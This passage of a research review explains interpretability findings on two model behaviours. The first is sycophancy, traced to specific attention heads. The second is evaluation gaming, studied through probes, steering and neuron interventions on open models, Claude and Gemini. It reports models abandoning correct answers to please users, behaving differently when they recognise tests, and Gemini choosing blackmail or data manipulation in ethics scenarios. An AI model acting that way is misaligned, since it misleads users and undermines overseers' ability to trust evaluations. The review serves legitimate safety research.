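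A logit is the score a model gives a possible token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Each term in the formula is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the target run's answer. Suppose D's logit is 4 higher than B's in Llama's plain run. Adding the user's opinion changes the difference to −2, so B is ahead, and a patch then raises the difference to +1. The formula then gives (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5.

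A value of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the original preference completely. In the example, the model already prefers D again at 0.5, as it would at any value above one third, so 0.5 does not mean that the patch works half the time.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

The researchers first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, this had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. Llama therefore retrieves its answer in roughly the second half of its 32 layers. In the run with the opinion, patches began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12, so information about the opinion had reached the last token and was affecting the outcome several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

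Patching single attention heads revealed two groups. Heads from layer 17 onwards, the answer retrieval heads, tended to have similar effects in both comparisons, with a correlation of 0.85. Among earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, and a few, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a strong effect only when the user had stated an opinion.

They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. When the user had stated a false opinion, a probe on the output of the opinion heads could identify the user's answer but could not identify the correct answer well. A probe on the retrieval heads could identify whichever answer the model was about to give.

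Restoring the four strongest opinion heads to their plain-run output cut Llama's sycophancy from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. This method requires a matching run without the opinion, so the researchers also tried ablation, which sets a head's entire output to zero. Ablating a small set of opinion heads eliminated most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy on plain questions only slightly. In the other two models, events occur in the same order, but the opinion is spread over more heads.

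| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer before answer retrieval | 16 | 17 | 27 |
| Sycophancy left after patching the strongest heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |
| Largest gain in accuracy under a false opinion from removing one head | 44 points | 16 points | 17.8 points |
| Largest loss in plain accuracy from removing one head | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

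Across the models, therefore, the opinion first reaches the last token and then biases retrieval. The small number of heads is specific to Llama.

Llama relies on mostly the same heads when the wording changes. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and also when the user objected after the model had already answered. Eight of ten also matched when the user only described the wrong option, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The heads therefore cannot simply be copying a letter or word from the user's message.

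The opinion heads seem to pass on something closer to a pointer than an answer. The researchers took pairs of unrelated trivia questions, each with its own false opinion, and copied a head's output from one question into the other. If the head carried the answer, the model should become more likely to give that answer even to the unrelated question. Copying a retrieval head had this effect. Copying an opinion head had only about a fifth as much effect, as expected if its output meant something like "the option this user named", which would not carry over to a different conversation.

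### Why earlier work placed the cause later

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had located sycophancy in the late layers of the same Llama model. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the early layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was ahead. The runs with and without an opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19, and by about layer 19 the user's answer dominated.

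Wang and colleagues confirmed their account by patching layer 32. Copying activations from a run without an opinion in the prompt into a run with one reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is Llama's last layer, and the vector at that layer determines the model's output. A patch there would affect almost any behaviour, so it can't show where the opinion starts to have an effect.

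The logit lens has a different limitation, because it detects only information already in the form of an output. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama, each of the four options stayed near chance (25%) up to layer 16, as the earlier work would suggest. The lens doesn't detect the arrival of a pointer to the user's preferred option, because the pointer is not an answer. Patching detects the pointer because it measures an activation's eventual effect on the output.

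Research on persuasion independently supports the two-step account, in which one part of the model selects an option and another delivers it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small set of middle-layer heads that copy whichever option they attend to, or take information from. Heads in shallower layers respond to persuasive keywords by redirecting that attention towards the wrong option.

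### A different route for "Are you sure?"

When the user expresses doubt but names no alternative, there is no option to point to. Chen and colleagues found that only four of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same in this case as when the user stated an opinion, and that the effects of early heads in the two cases were only weakly correlated (0.27). Some heads slightly favoured the correct answer when the user named a wrong one, but worked against it when the user only expressed doubt. These heads appear to suppress the original answer.

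*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a study of another model, Gemma-3, is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. The study compared the 32 heads from which a probe could best detect sycophancy with the 32 from which it did worst. The high-scoring heads attended mostly to the end of the dialogue, where the user disagrees. Steering these heads by adding a vector to their activations made the model less sycophantic. However, knowing where a head gets its information is not enough to tell what it does with that information, and suppressing an old answer is only one possibility.

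There is also less evidence about bare doubt, which changed Llama's answer on 38.6% of known questions, but Mistral's on only 10.7% and Gemma-2's on 0.8%. That left 12 usable questions for Gemma-2, too few to analyse its heads.

Giving way may not correspond to a single adjustable direction in a model's activations. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no usable direction in the models tested. It also describes earlier work in which probes could detect sycophancy in the residual stream, but steering worked only in a few middle-layer heads.

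### Agreement and praise

A model can flatter a user without changing its answers, but researchers have often treated flattery and agreement as one trait. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. If a user thinks that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that agrees and calls the user brilliant shows both the first behaviour and the third.

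For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's activations over examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it. The difference is a direction in activation space. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, true and false agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. Praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer.

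They then steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the original activation, w is the direction and α sets the strength. Steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers. The largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where the corresponding figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points.

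On more realistic questions about common misconceptions, steering still affected the intended kind of agreement several times as much as anything else. A developer who reduces false agreement may therefore leave flattery unchanged. But earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector, because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with several behaviours.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are functionally independent. Their results show that agreement and praise can vary separately at the points where the researchers intervened, but behaviours with separate late stages can still share an earlier cause. The researchers also added the praise to the example replies themselves, so those examples could not show what leads a model to flatter someone.

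True and false agreement differ by definition in whether the claim is true, and Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer. Part of the difference between the two directions may therefore come from the model's representation of whether the claim is true, rather than from separate machinery for sincere and insincere agreement. The researchers leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

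### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Llama-3.1-8B runs all 1,024 of its attention heads on every token, so researchers need a way to tell which ones help produce sycophancy.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the activity can change the behaviour and changing the behaviour can change the activity. The part is irrelevant if neither is possible, and the test is inconclusive if only one is.

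The opinion heads seem to pass both halves of the test. Patching them changes Llama's answer, which satisfies the bottom-up half. For the top-down half, adding the user's opinion can make Llama defer to the user, and it also changes the heads' output, as shown by a probe that can now read the user's answer from it.

The answer retrieval heads pass for the same reasons, although they work equally well when Llama answers correctly. Whether to emphasise them depends on the question. They help explain how Llama produces "B" at all, while the opinion heads explain why it produces "B" rather than "D". A mechanism for a failure can thus consist largely of parts that are working normally.

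### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) describes a flaw in the top-down half of Craver's test. Craver relied on Woodward's interventions, which may affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. But a whole cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes too.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. The movement consists partly of certain cells releasing potassium. A touch therefore affects both the movement and the cells, and it reaches the cells by a separate route rather than through the movement. Every possible cause of the movement has the same problem, so no top-down experiment can satisfy Woodward's conditions. Taken strictly, the test would imply that no mechanism has any components.

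The objection also applies to Llama. The user's opinion changes the activity of the opinion heads, and this activity is part of how the model comes to defer to the user, not a result of its deferring.

One could respond by allowing wholes and parts to cause each other, but most philosophers of mechanism reject this. One could also relax Woodward's conditions for cases where one variable depends on another without being its effect. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that Woodward's relaxed version leads to a contradiction, because it classifies the relation between whole and part as causal, while that relation is not causal under the theory of mechanisms.

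Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied by redescribing the experiments. They treat a behaviour as a process from an input to an output, and a component as something causally between the two. In a top-down experiment the researcher changes the input, which is not made of the parts, so Woodward's conditions no longer pose a problem. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. They hold that four results together suffice to show that a neuron, or any other active part, is a component.

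| Required result | Roundworm | Llama with a stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the input while blocking the part alters the output | Touch the head and silence a neuron; the worm fails to reverse | State the opinion and patch or remove the opinion heads; sycophancy falls |
| Stimulating the part produces the output | Stimulate the neuron; the worm reverses | Copy the heads' output from a run with the opinion into a plain run; the wrong answer should appear |
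| Supplying the input activates the part as the output occurs | Touch the head; the neuron fires and the worm reverses | State the opinion; a probe can read the user's answer from the heads as the model gives way |
| The part's activity matches across these experiments | Stimulate the neuron only as a touch would | Use outputs that the heads produce in ordinary runs |

Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for the first and third rows but none for the second, because when they tested whether heads cause sycophancy, they always patched from the plain run into the run with the opinion. Wang and colleagues did induce sycophancy in plain runs, but they replaced activations at the last layer, which doesn't test particular heads. A simple experiment would be to copy only the activations of the opinion heads into a plain run. If Llama then gave the user's answer without having seen the opinion,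 these heads would be enough to redirect it. If it did not, other components that respond to the opinion would also be needed.

The matching requirement exists because an extreme intervention can work differently from the normal process. Overstimulating the worm's neuron can kill it, which a light touch never does. Setting a head's output to zero carries a similar risk, since the head may never produce zero in ordinary use. Patching carries less of this risk because it substitutes an output that the head produces when nobody has stated an opinion.

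### What the reply gives up

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this reply turns constitution into a kind of causation. Finding a component now means finding an intermediate cause, whereas Craver originally aimed to describe the different relation between parts and a whole. The objection matters for the philosophical theory but hardly affects the experiments. Craver and colleagues compare their account to causal mediation, the analysis of intermediate causes, which is the method Chen and colleagues used on Llama.

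A more practical objection is that the new criterion can't rule anything out. Craver had used his original test to exclude blood flow from the mechanism of thinking, because people can still perform a task when the usual increase in blood flow is prevented. Under the new criterion, a part that fails the tests may still be a component. Craver and colleagues accept this, and give the kidneys as an example. Either kidney alone can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no visible effect, although both normally do the work.

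Language models may contain backups of this kind. A head whose removal changes nothing could be irrelevant, or other heads could be compensating for it. The patching results therefore support including the opinion heads in the mechanism, but they do not show what else belongs to it.

Baumgartner and Casini also argue that "causally between" is ambiguous. It might only mean that the input affects the part and the part affects the output. But the input might affect the part only under some conditions, and the part might affect the output only under others, so that no influence passes from the input through the part to the output. They construct such a case in which all four required results hold.

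Chen and colleagues' patching largely avoids this problem because it tests both links, from the opinion to a head's output and from that output to the answer, under the same conditions. The plain and deceptive prompts differ only in the opinion, so any difference in a head's output must come from the opinion. Undoing that difference within the same run changes the answer.

Passive parts are harder to classify. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component because the bicycle does not work without it. Baumgartner and Casini reply that pedalling does not affect the bracket, so the bracket cannot lie causally between pedalling and moving. If every condition that movement depends on counted as a component, gravity would be one too. Llama's final conversion from vector to probabilities is similar. Its weights stay the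 same whatever the user believes, but the model could not answer without it.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that defines components using the original difficulty, that nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts. A part is a component if it belongs to a smallest possible set of parts such that everything that changes the whole also changes at least one member of the set, and this remains true however many further causes researchers test. By this definition, both kidneys are components and the bracket is not.

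In Llama, whether a set of heads meets the definition depends on which phenomenon it is meant to explain. Asking "Are you sure?" also makes the model abandon correct answers, but largely through other heads. So the opinion heads alone are unlikely to form a complete set for "abandoning a correct answer". They are a better candidate for the narrower behaviour of adopting an answer the user has named. Researchers who want a single mechanism for sycophancy would have to add more parts until the set covered every way of producing it.

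### Why the heads defer, and where else they might

Knowing that certain heads carry the user's opinion does not explain why the model's answer follows it. Chen and colleagues looked for the same heads in the base version of Llama, before its training as an assistant. The prompt mentioned no user and stated a wrong answer as fact. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and chat versions, but the chat version's ten strongest had more than twice the effect they had in the base version. Training as an assistant therefore strengthened an existing pathway, and the explanation for that would have to come from the training data and rewards.

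This result also casts some doubt on the name "opinion heads". If these heads respond to a bare statement, they may carry any answer stated in the preceding text, whether or not it comes from a user the model could please.

Wang and colleagues found little evidence that the models they tested defer to users because of their expertise. Presenting the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate of sycophancy by at most 4.4% in any of the seven models. Sycophancy did depend somewhat on whose belief was stated, and was 13.6% higher on average for "I believe" than for "They believe". The researchers conclude that the models do not represent expertise internally, but they based this on activations in the last layer. A model could represent the user's expertise in an earlier layer without using it.

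It is also unclear whether larger models work the same way. Chen and colleagues studied only models with up to nine billion weights, and their prompts made the models answer immediately, without written reasoning. Vennemeyer and colleagues found similar relations between the directions for agreement and praise in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but they steered only models with up to 30 billion weights and did not trace individual heads in any of them.

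Open-ended flattery differs even more from what these experiments tested. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of something the user contributed. When a chatbot calls a weak essay superb, there is no correct letter for a patch to restore, and the exaggeration may span several paragraphs. To trace it the same way, researchers would first need to measure how highly the model would rate the essay if someone else had written it.

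## Tracing the computation inside the model: evaluation gaming

Evaluation gaming is a difference between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. Researchers studying it therefore lack the convenient starting point that Chen and colleagues had, which was an answer that changed when the user stated an opinion. To explain evaluation gaming, researchers have to show that the model represents that it is being tested (recognition), that this representation affects what the model does (influence), and that its behaviour therefore differs between test and use (the gap).

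People often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for all three. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The evaluator was reasonably cautious, but the remarks showed only that the model recognized the tests. It might have behaved the same way without noticing them.

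### Reading recognition from activations

Heidari and colleagues looked for recognition of evaluation in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they computed a direction, the difference between the average activations for the two framings, and scored new prompts by how far their activations extended along that direction.

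They then scored 100 real user messages and 100 questions from a benchmark on honesty. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen benchmark question scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen user message. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probe exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but it did worse than chance at several layers, particularly in the Olmo models.

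User messages and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on these differences, because the prompts in each of the 16 pairs match in all three. But the probe could still respond to something that benchmark questions share with talk of evaluators, such as a formal tone.

The models hardly ever mentioned a test. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 outputs from each model on a scale from 0 to 3 for stated awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and most of the rest scored 1, meaning a weak or ambiguous sign.

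Prompts that scored as more test-like on the probe were not noticeably more likely to lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation between the two scores stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model. It was low partly because 94% of outputs shared the same score. With that many ties, even a probe that ranked every flagged output above every unflagged one would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. The comparison with random directions is more informative, because in four of the six models the strongest correlation for a random direction was higher than the strongest for the probe.

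A model can also mention being tested less often while getting better at recognizing tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI figures for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

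### When the answer breaks and the information survives

A model's answers about whether it is being tested can depend on superficial features of the prompt. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then varied format and purpose separately, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost exactly chance, because it had mostly been recognising the format.

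In another experiment, researchers asked the models whether they were under developer oversight, then reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. Even the mildest rewording significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models. Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8% on the reworded prompts. A probe trained on activations from the original prompts still separated the two kinds of reworded prompt with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

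Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewording damages the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact. The information is certainly still there, but the probe was trained on the same collection of questions and may have learned which subjects go with which label, since rewording preserves the subject matter. Probes built from general contrasting prompts reached at most 0.86 on these questions. The only behaviour that broke was also the model's answer to a question about its situation. A model that fails to report a test correctly might or might not still refuse more requests during one.

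A further difficulty is that nobody knows whether a model has silently recognised a particular prompt as a test. To try to create a case where they would know, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard knowledge benchmark. When the system prompt stated that the model was not under evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark where they tried this.

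They then tested whether interpretability methods built on the original model could predict the sign from activations that came before it. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and the best method of any kind reached 0.717. On one of the four, every method was close to chance. On another, the prompt's first word, either "Answer" or "Make", alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a probe could have scored very well there without detecting recognition.

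The sign is an imperfect label for recognizing safety tests, which is the recognition that matters most in evaluation gaming. It appeared in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, although the original model commented on being evaluated in about 14% of its reasoning there. The trained model seems to have learned to mark exam-like questions more often than requests that look like safety tests.

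### Recognition through the training of Olmo

The developers of Olmo 3 released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from several stages of training. Heidari and colleagues compared the base model with checkpoints taken after each of three later stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and further training for reasoning. The table gives the share of outputs with any sign of stated awareness.

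| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

A probe could already separate tests from ordinary messages in the base models. It did better after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed at about the same level. The probe's direction also changed little after that stage, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 across the three later checkpoints. The base model's direction was less similar to the later ones, at 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger.

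The last stage therefore made the 32B model mention tests more often without much change in the probe's readings. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump with different prompts. On harmful requests, the 32B checkpoints' stated awareness was similar after the first two stages of fine-tuning and much higher after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

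The effect of steering follows a different course. In the 32B model, it was largest in the base checkpoint, smaller after fine-tuning, and larger again after the reasoning stage. A direction can thus be easy to read at a stage where steering along it has relatively little effect. Heidari and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect grows at every stage, but this is true only of the 7B model.

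### What a steering effect shows

Researchers mostly test influence by steering a model towards or away from the direction for "test" and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

A steering effect shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that it explains the behaviour seen in ordinary runs. Similarly, knowing that an injection of adrenaline raises heart rate does not tell a doctor why a particular patient's heart is racing. The activation may never vary as much in ordinary runs as it does under steering. The added vector may also change behaviour without acting through the model's recognition that it is being evaluated, for instance because it contains part of the direction for refusing requests.

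To show that recognising a test normally *does* cause a behaviour, researchers would have to find a difference in activations between natural runs, undo only that difference, and see the behaviour change. Chen and colleagues could do this for sycophancy because they had a matching prompt without the user's opinion. It is much harder to write a prompt that matches a safety test in everything except being recognisable as one.

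Early steering results were mixed. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered QwQ-32B on HarmBench. Its rate of stated test awareness, normally 22.9%, fell to zero when they steered away from awareness and rose to 54.7% when they steered towards it. The effects on safety varied in both direction and size across the models and tasks in the paper.

The result also depends on where and how strongly researchers steer. Nayan and colleagues found only marginal effects on several models when they steered a single layer. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers together, the share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had no such effect. But steering towards "evaluation" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering towards "deployment" made it less likely to. If the representation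 normally has this effect, Llama would behave less safely in tests than in use.

Some steering experiments do not measure a model's choices. Heidari and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's average score for stated awareness by about 1.5 points on their 0-to-3 scale. This shows that the direction can affect what a model says about tests, but they did not measure whether steering made the model more honest or more cautious.

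Steering with directions other than those for recognising tests can also raise a model's stated evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with directions related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with directions related to scheming. Sycophancy and evaluation awareness may share a cause in this model, such as sensitivity to what the other party expects, or the vectors may just overlap.

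### Taking apart an effect on refusal

Feng and colleagues went furthest in separating these possibilities. They worked with neurons, the small units in the part of each layer that processes one token position at a time. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

The researchers ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between sentences in which a model mentioned being tested and the other sentences in the same reasoning. They then held the top-ranked neurons at their average activity for the other sentences. Without this intervention, the rate of stated awareness of being tested ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons this way reduced it to at most 1.4%.

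In QwQ-32B, holding 1,000 neurons fixed sharply reduced remarks about tests but hardly changed how often the model refused harmful requests. Holding more neurons fixed reduced refusals as well. Refusals may have fallen because the model no longer read its own remarks about testing before it answered, because its unstated recognition of the test was weaker, or because the neurons' vectors pointed partly towards refusal, so holding them fixed removed a direct push to refuse.

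To check the effect of QwQ's remarks about being tested, Feng and colleagues selected questions on which it made no such remarks, either with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed still reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons fixed reduced them to 54.5%. The loss of these remarks therefore cannot explain the fall to 46.4%.

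They then tested the direct push. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and let r be a vector of length 1 in the direction of refusal. They removed the part of the change that lies along r and applied the rest:

Δ′ = Δ − (r · Δ)r

Remarks about tests stayed rare, but some of the refusals returned. The difference in refusals between the two versions of the intervention measures the direct effect.

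| Possible route to fewer refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Missing remarks about tests | 4–10%, and possibly zero |
| Loss of the direct push towards refusal | 48–57% |
| Weaker unstated recognition, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

The 39–47% is an upper limit on the effect of unstated recognition, since it includes the effects of whatever else the intervention disturbed. Researchers running an ordinary steering experiment would have attributed the whole fall to evaluation awareness.

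Feng and colleagues conclude that the same neurons carry both awareness and refusal, but the neurons' direct push toward refusal is harder to interpret. If they become active because QwQ has recognised a test, the push is one way in which recognition produces refusal. If they become active because a request looks suspicious, that request could cause both the remark about testing and the refusal. One of the neurons promotes the words "probe", "test" and "careful", which fits either explanation. Researchers could try to separate the two by varying the signs of a test while keeping the request equally harmful.

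### Steering experiments on Claude

Developers have run similar experiments on frontier models before releasing them. The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. The model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved.

The researchers then inhibited directions related to tests, fiction and suspicious content. This reduced the remarks about testing for every direction they tried, and for some it also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Inhibiting ten random features of the model's activations led to no misbehaviour, so the effect was probably not just a result of disturbing the model.

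The interventions raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but it stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the same interventions, which suggests that the later version's good behaviour depended less on recognising tests.

Unlike most steering studies, this one also examined runs without steering. Anthropic checked whether the features for test recognition predicted the earlier version's behaviour in 1,000 such runs. Among runs where the model did not say it was being tested, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that recognition normally affects the model's behaviour, though it accounts for only a small part of the variation. The evidence is correlational, and a scenario that looks contrived might also discourage misbehaviour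 for other reasons.

Anthropic points out that noticing a test could simply remind Claude of its ethical principles. So even if recognizing a test affects Claude, this would not show that it was trying to deceive its testers.

Later Claude models have not shown a consistent pattern. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5, in which steering reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested but had little effect on misbehaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios like those in its tests, and Hua guesses that this made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. He also notes that Anthropic steered only a middle layer and did not eliminate stated awareness, so the small effect may be partly due to weak steering.

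thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's evaluation awareness modestly increased certain kinds of misbehaviour. In Opus 4.7, inhibiting it raised deception more than it had in earlier models. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview to inhibit this awareness made it more willing to assist with misuse and follow harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

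Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour so far were "only modest". The evidence from Claude suggests that recognising tests has some influence on behaviour in several models, and that how much depends on the model and on what the test measures.

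### When remarks about a test change little

Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. In one experiment, researchers did this with eight open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, on benchmarks of safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. About a third of the way through the reasoning, they inserted a sentence in which the model recognises a test, then let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a general reflective sentence that did not mention testing.

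On average across the models, the sentence about testing had almost no effect on any of the four benchmarks. Removing remarks the models had made on their own had only small effects. In unedited reasoning, answer shares differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between runs that mentioned a test and runs that did not.

However, putting the sentence at the very start of the reasoning increased noncommittal political answers by 11.3 points. The answer may already be largely fixed by the time a model would normally mention a test. That would also fit Feng and colleagues' finding that only a small share of QwQ's refusals could be attributed to its remarks.

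This result has limits. Most of the models' answers were already safe, so recognising a test could not make them much safer. The averages also hide differences between models, and Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety. After the researchers removed a remark, models often wrote another one, which suggests that whatever produced it was still there. Donnelly and colleagues cite this work alongside other studies in which models that state awareness behave more safely, so the question is not settled. At most, the experiment shows that the *remarks* usually matter little. Recognising a test could still influence a model that doesn't mention it.

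### Noticing an artificial setting and inferring its purpose

A model can realise that a scenario is invented without working out what it tests. Someone who finds a bundle of fake banknotes might suspect a test of honesty, but on a film set they would probably pick up the money and act the scene.

Google DeepMind found that Gemini often behaved badly in ethical tests even after writing that the situation was contrived. Its researchers used a blackmail scenario, a version of the guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated, and 40 workplace scenarios in which a task conflicted with ethical considerations. They had another model read Gemini's reasoning and classify how Gemini interpreted its situation.

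| What Gemini's reasoning suggested | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap meant to provoke a safety violation | Fewer |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

In one blackmail run, Gemini described the plot as a puzzle whose solution was to blackmail the executive. A single measure of "evaluation awareness" would group this run with others in which Gemini recognised an ethics test and behaved well. The opposite effects could then cancel out, making recognition seem to have no influence. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise argues that evaluation awareness divides into several framings that affect behaviour differently, and recommends that evaluators report them separately.

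Google DeepMind says it has no direct causal evidence that Gemini's interpretation produced its actions. A model already inclined towards a forbidden solution might describe the situation as a puzzle because of that inclination. Some runs fit neither pattern well. In one, Gemini called the task a classic test of AI ethics, then manipulated the data anyway and praised the cleverness of the puzzle.

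Evaluators therefore can't safely make the usual assumption that recognizing a test makes a model's results look too good. Gemini might behave better in real use than in these tests, because real work seldom looks like a puzzle. It might also apply its puzzle-solving habits to real work that resembles a puzzle.

### From the laboratory to a gap in use

Nearly all the prompts in these experiments are tests of some kind, so a change in refusals or misbehaviour does not directly measure how differently models behave in tests and in real use. Researchers can vary what a prompt says about its setting, but this is not quite the same as comparing a test with real use. Nayan and colleagues added different framings to harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response,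 and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because compliance fell under both framings, much of the change may have come from drawing attention to consequences of any kind, rather than from gaming.

*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* instead tried to change what models do once they recognise a test. The researchers trained models on invented documents about helping evaluators form accurate beliefs about how a model behaves in deployment. In five of seven settings, this training closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in evaluation and in deployment. In the other two, it did about as well as training on control documents or instructing the model to cooperate.

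In GPT-4.1-mini, the cooperation documents reduced a gap of 5% to zero, the control documents left it unchanged, and documents that encouraged the opposite attitude widened it to 20%. The comparison with the control shows that the content of the documents mattered, and that training can change how much a model's behaviour differs between the two conditions. But the experiment does not show how large the gap is for a model in everyday use.

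The table shows how far the experiments on particular models have established each part of the explanation.

| Model | Recognition | Influence on choices | Gap between test and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models studied by Heidari and colleagues | Readable at the best layer, rarely stated | Not measured | Not measured |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Readable | Steering has an effect, in the opposite direction to gaming | Not measured in real use |
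| QwQ-32B | Readable and often stated | Possible for part of the effect on refusal | Not measured in real use |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Readable and often stated | Likely in some tests, but small | Not measured in these experiments |
| Gemini | Often stated | Correlations in both directions | Not measured in real use |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not enough to tell from the gap alone | Training can change the response to a test | 5% in an experimental setting |

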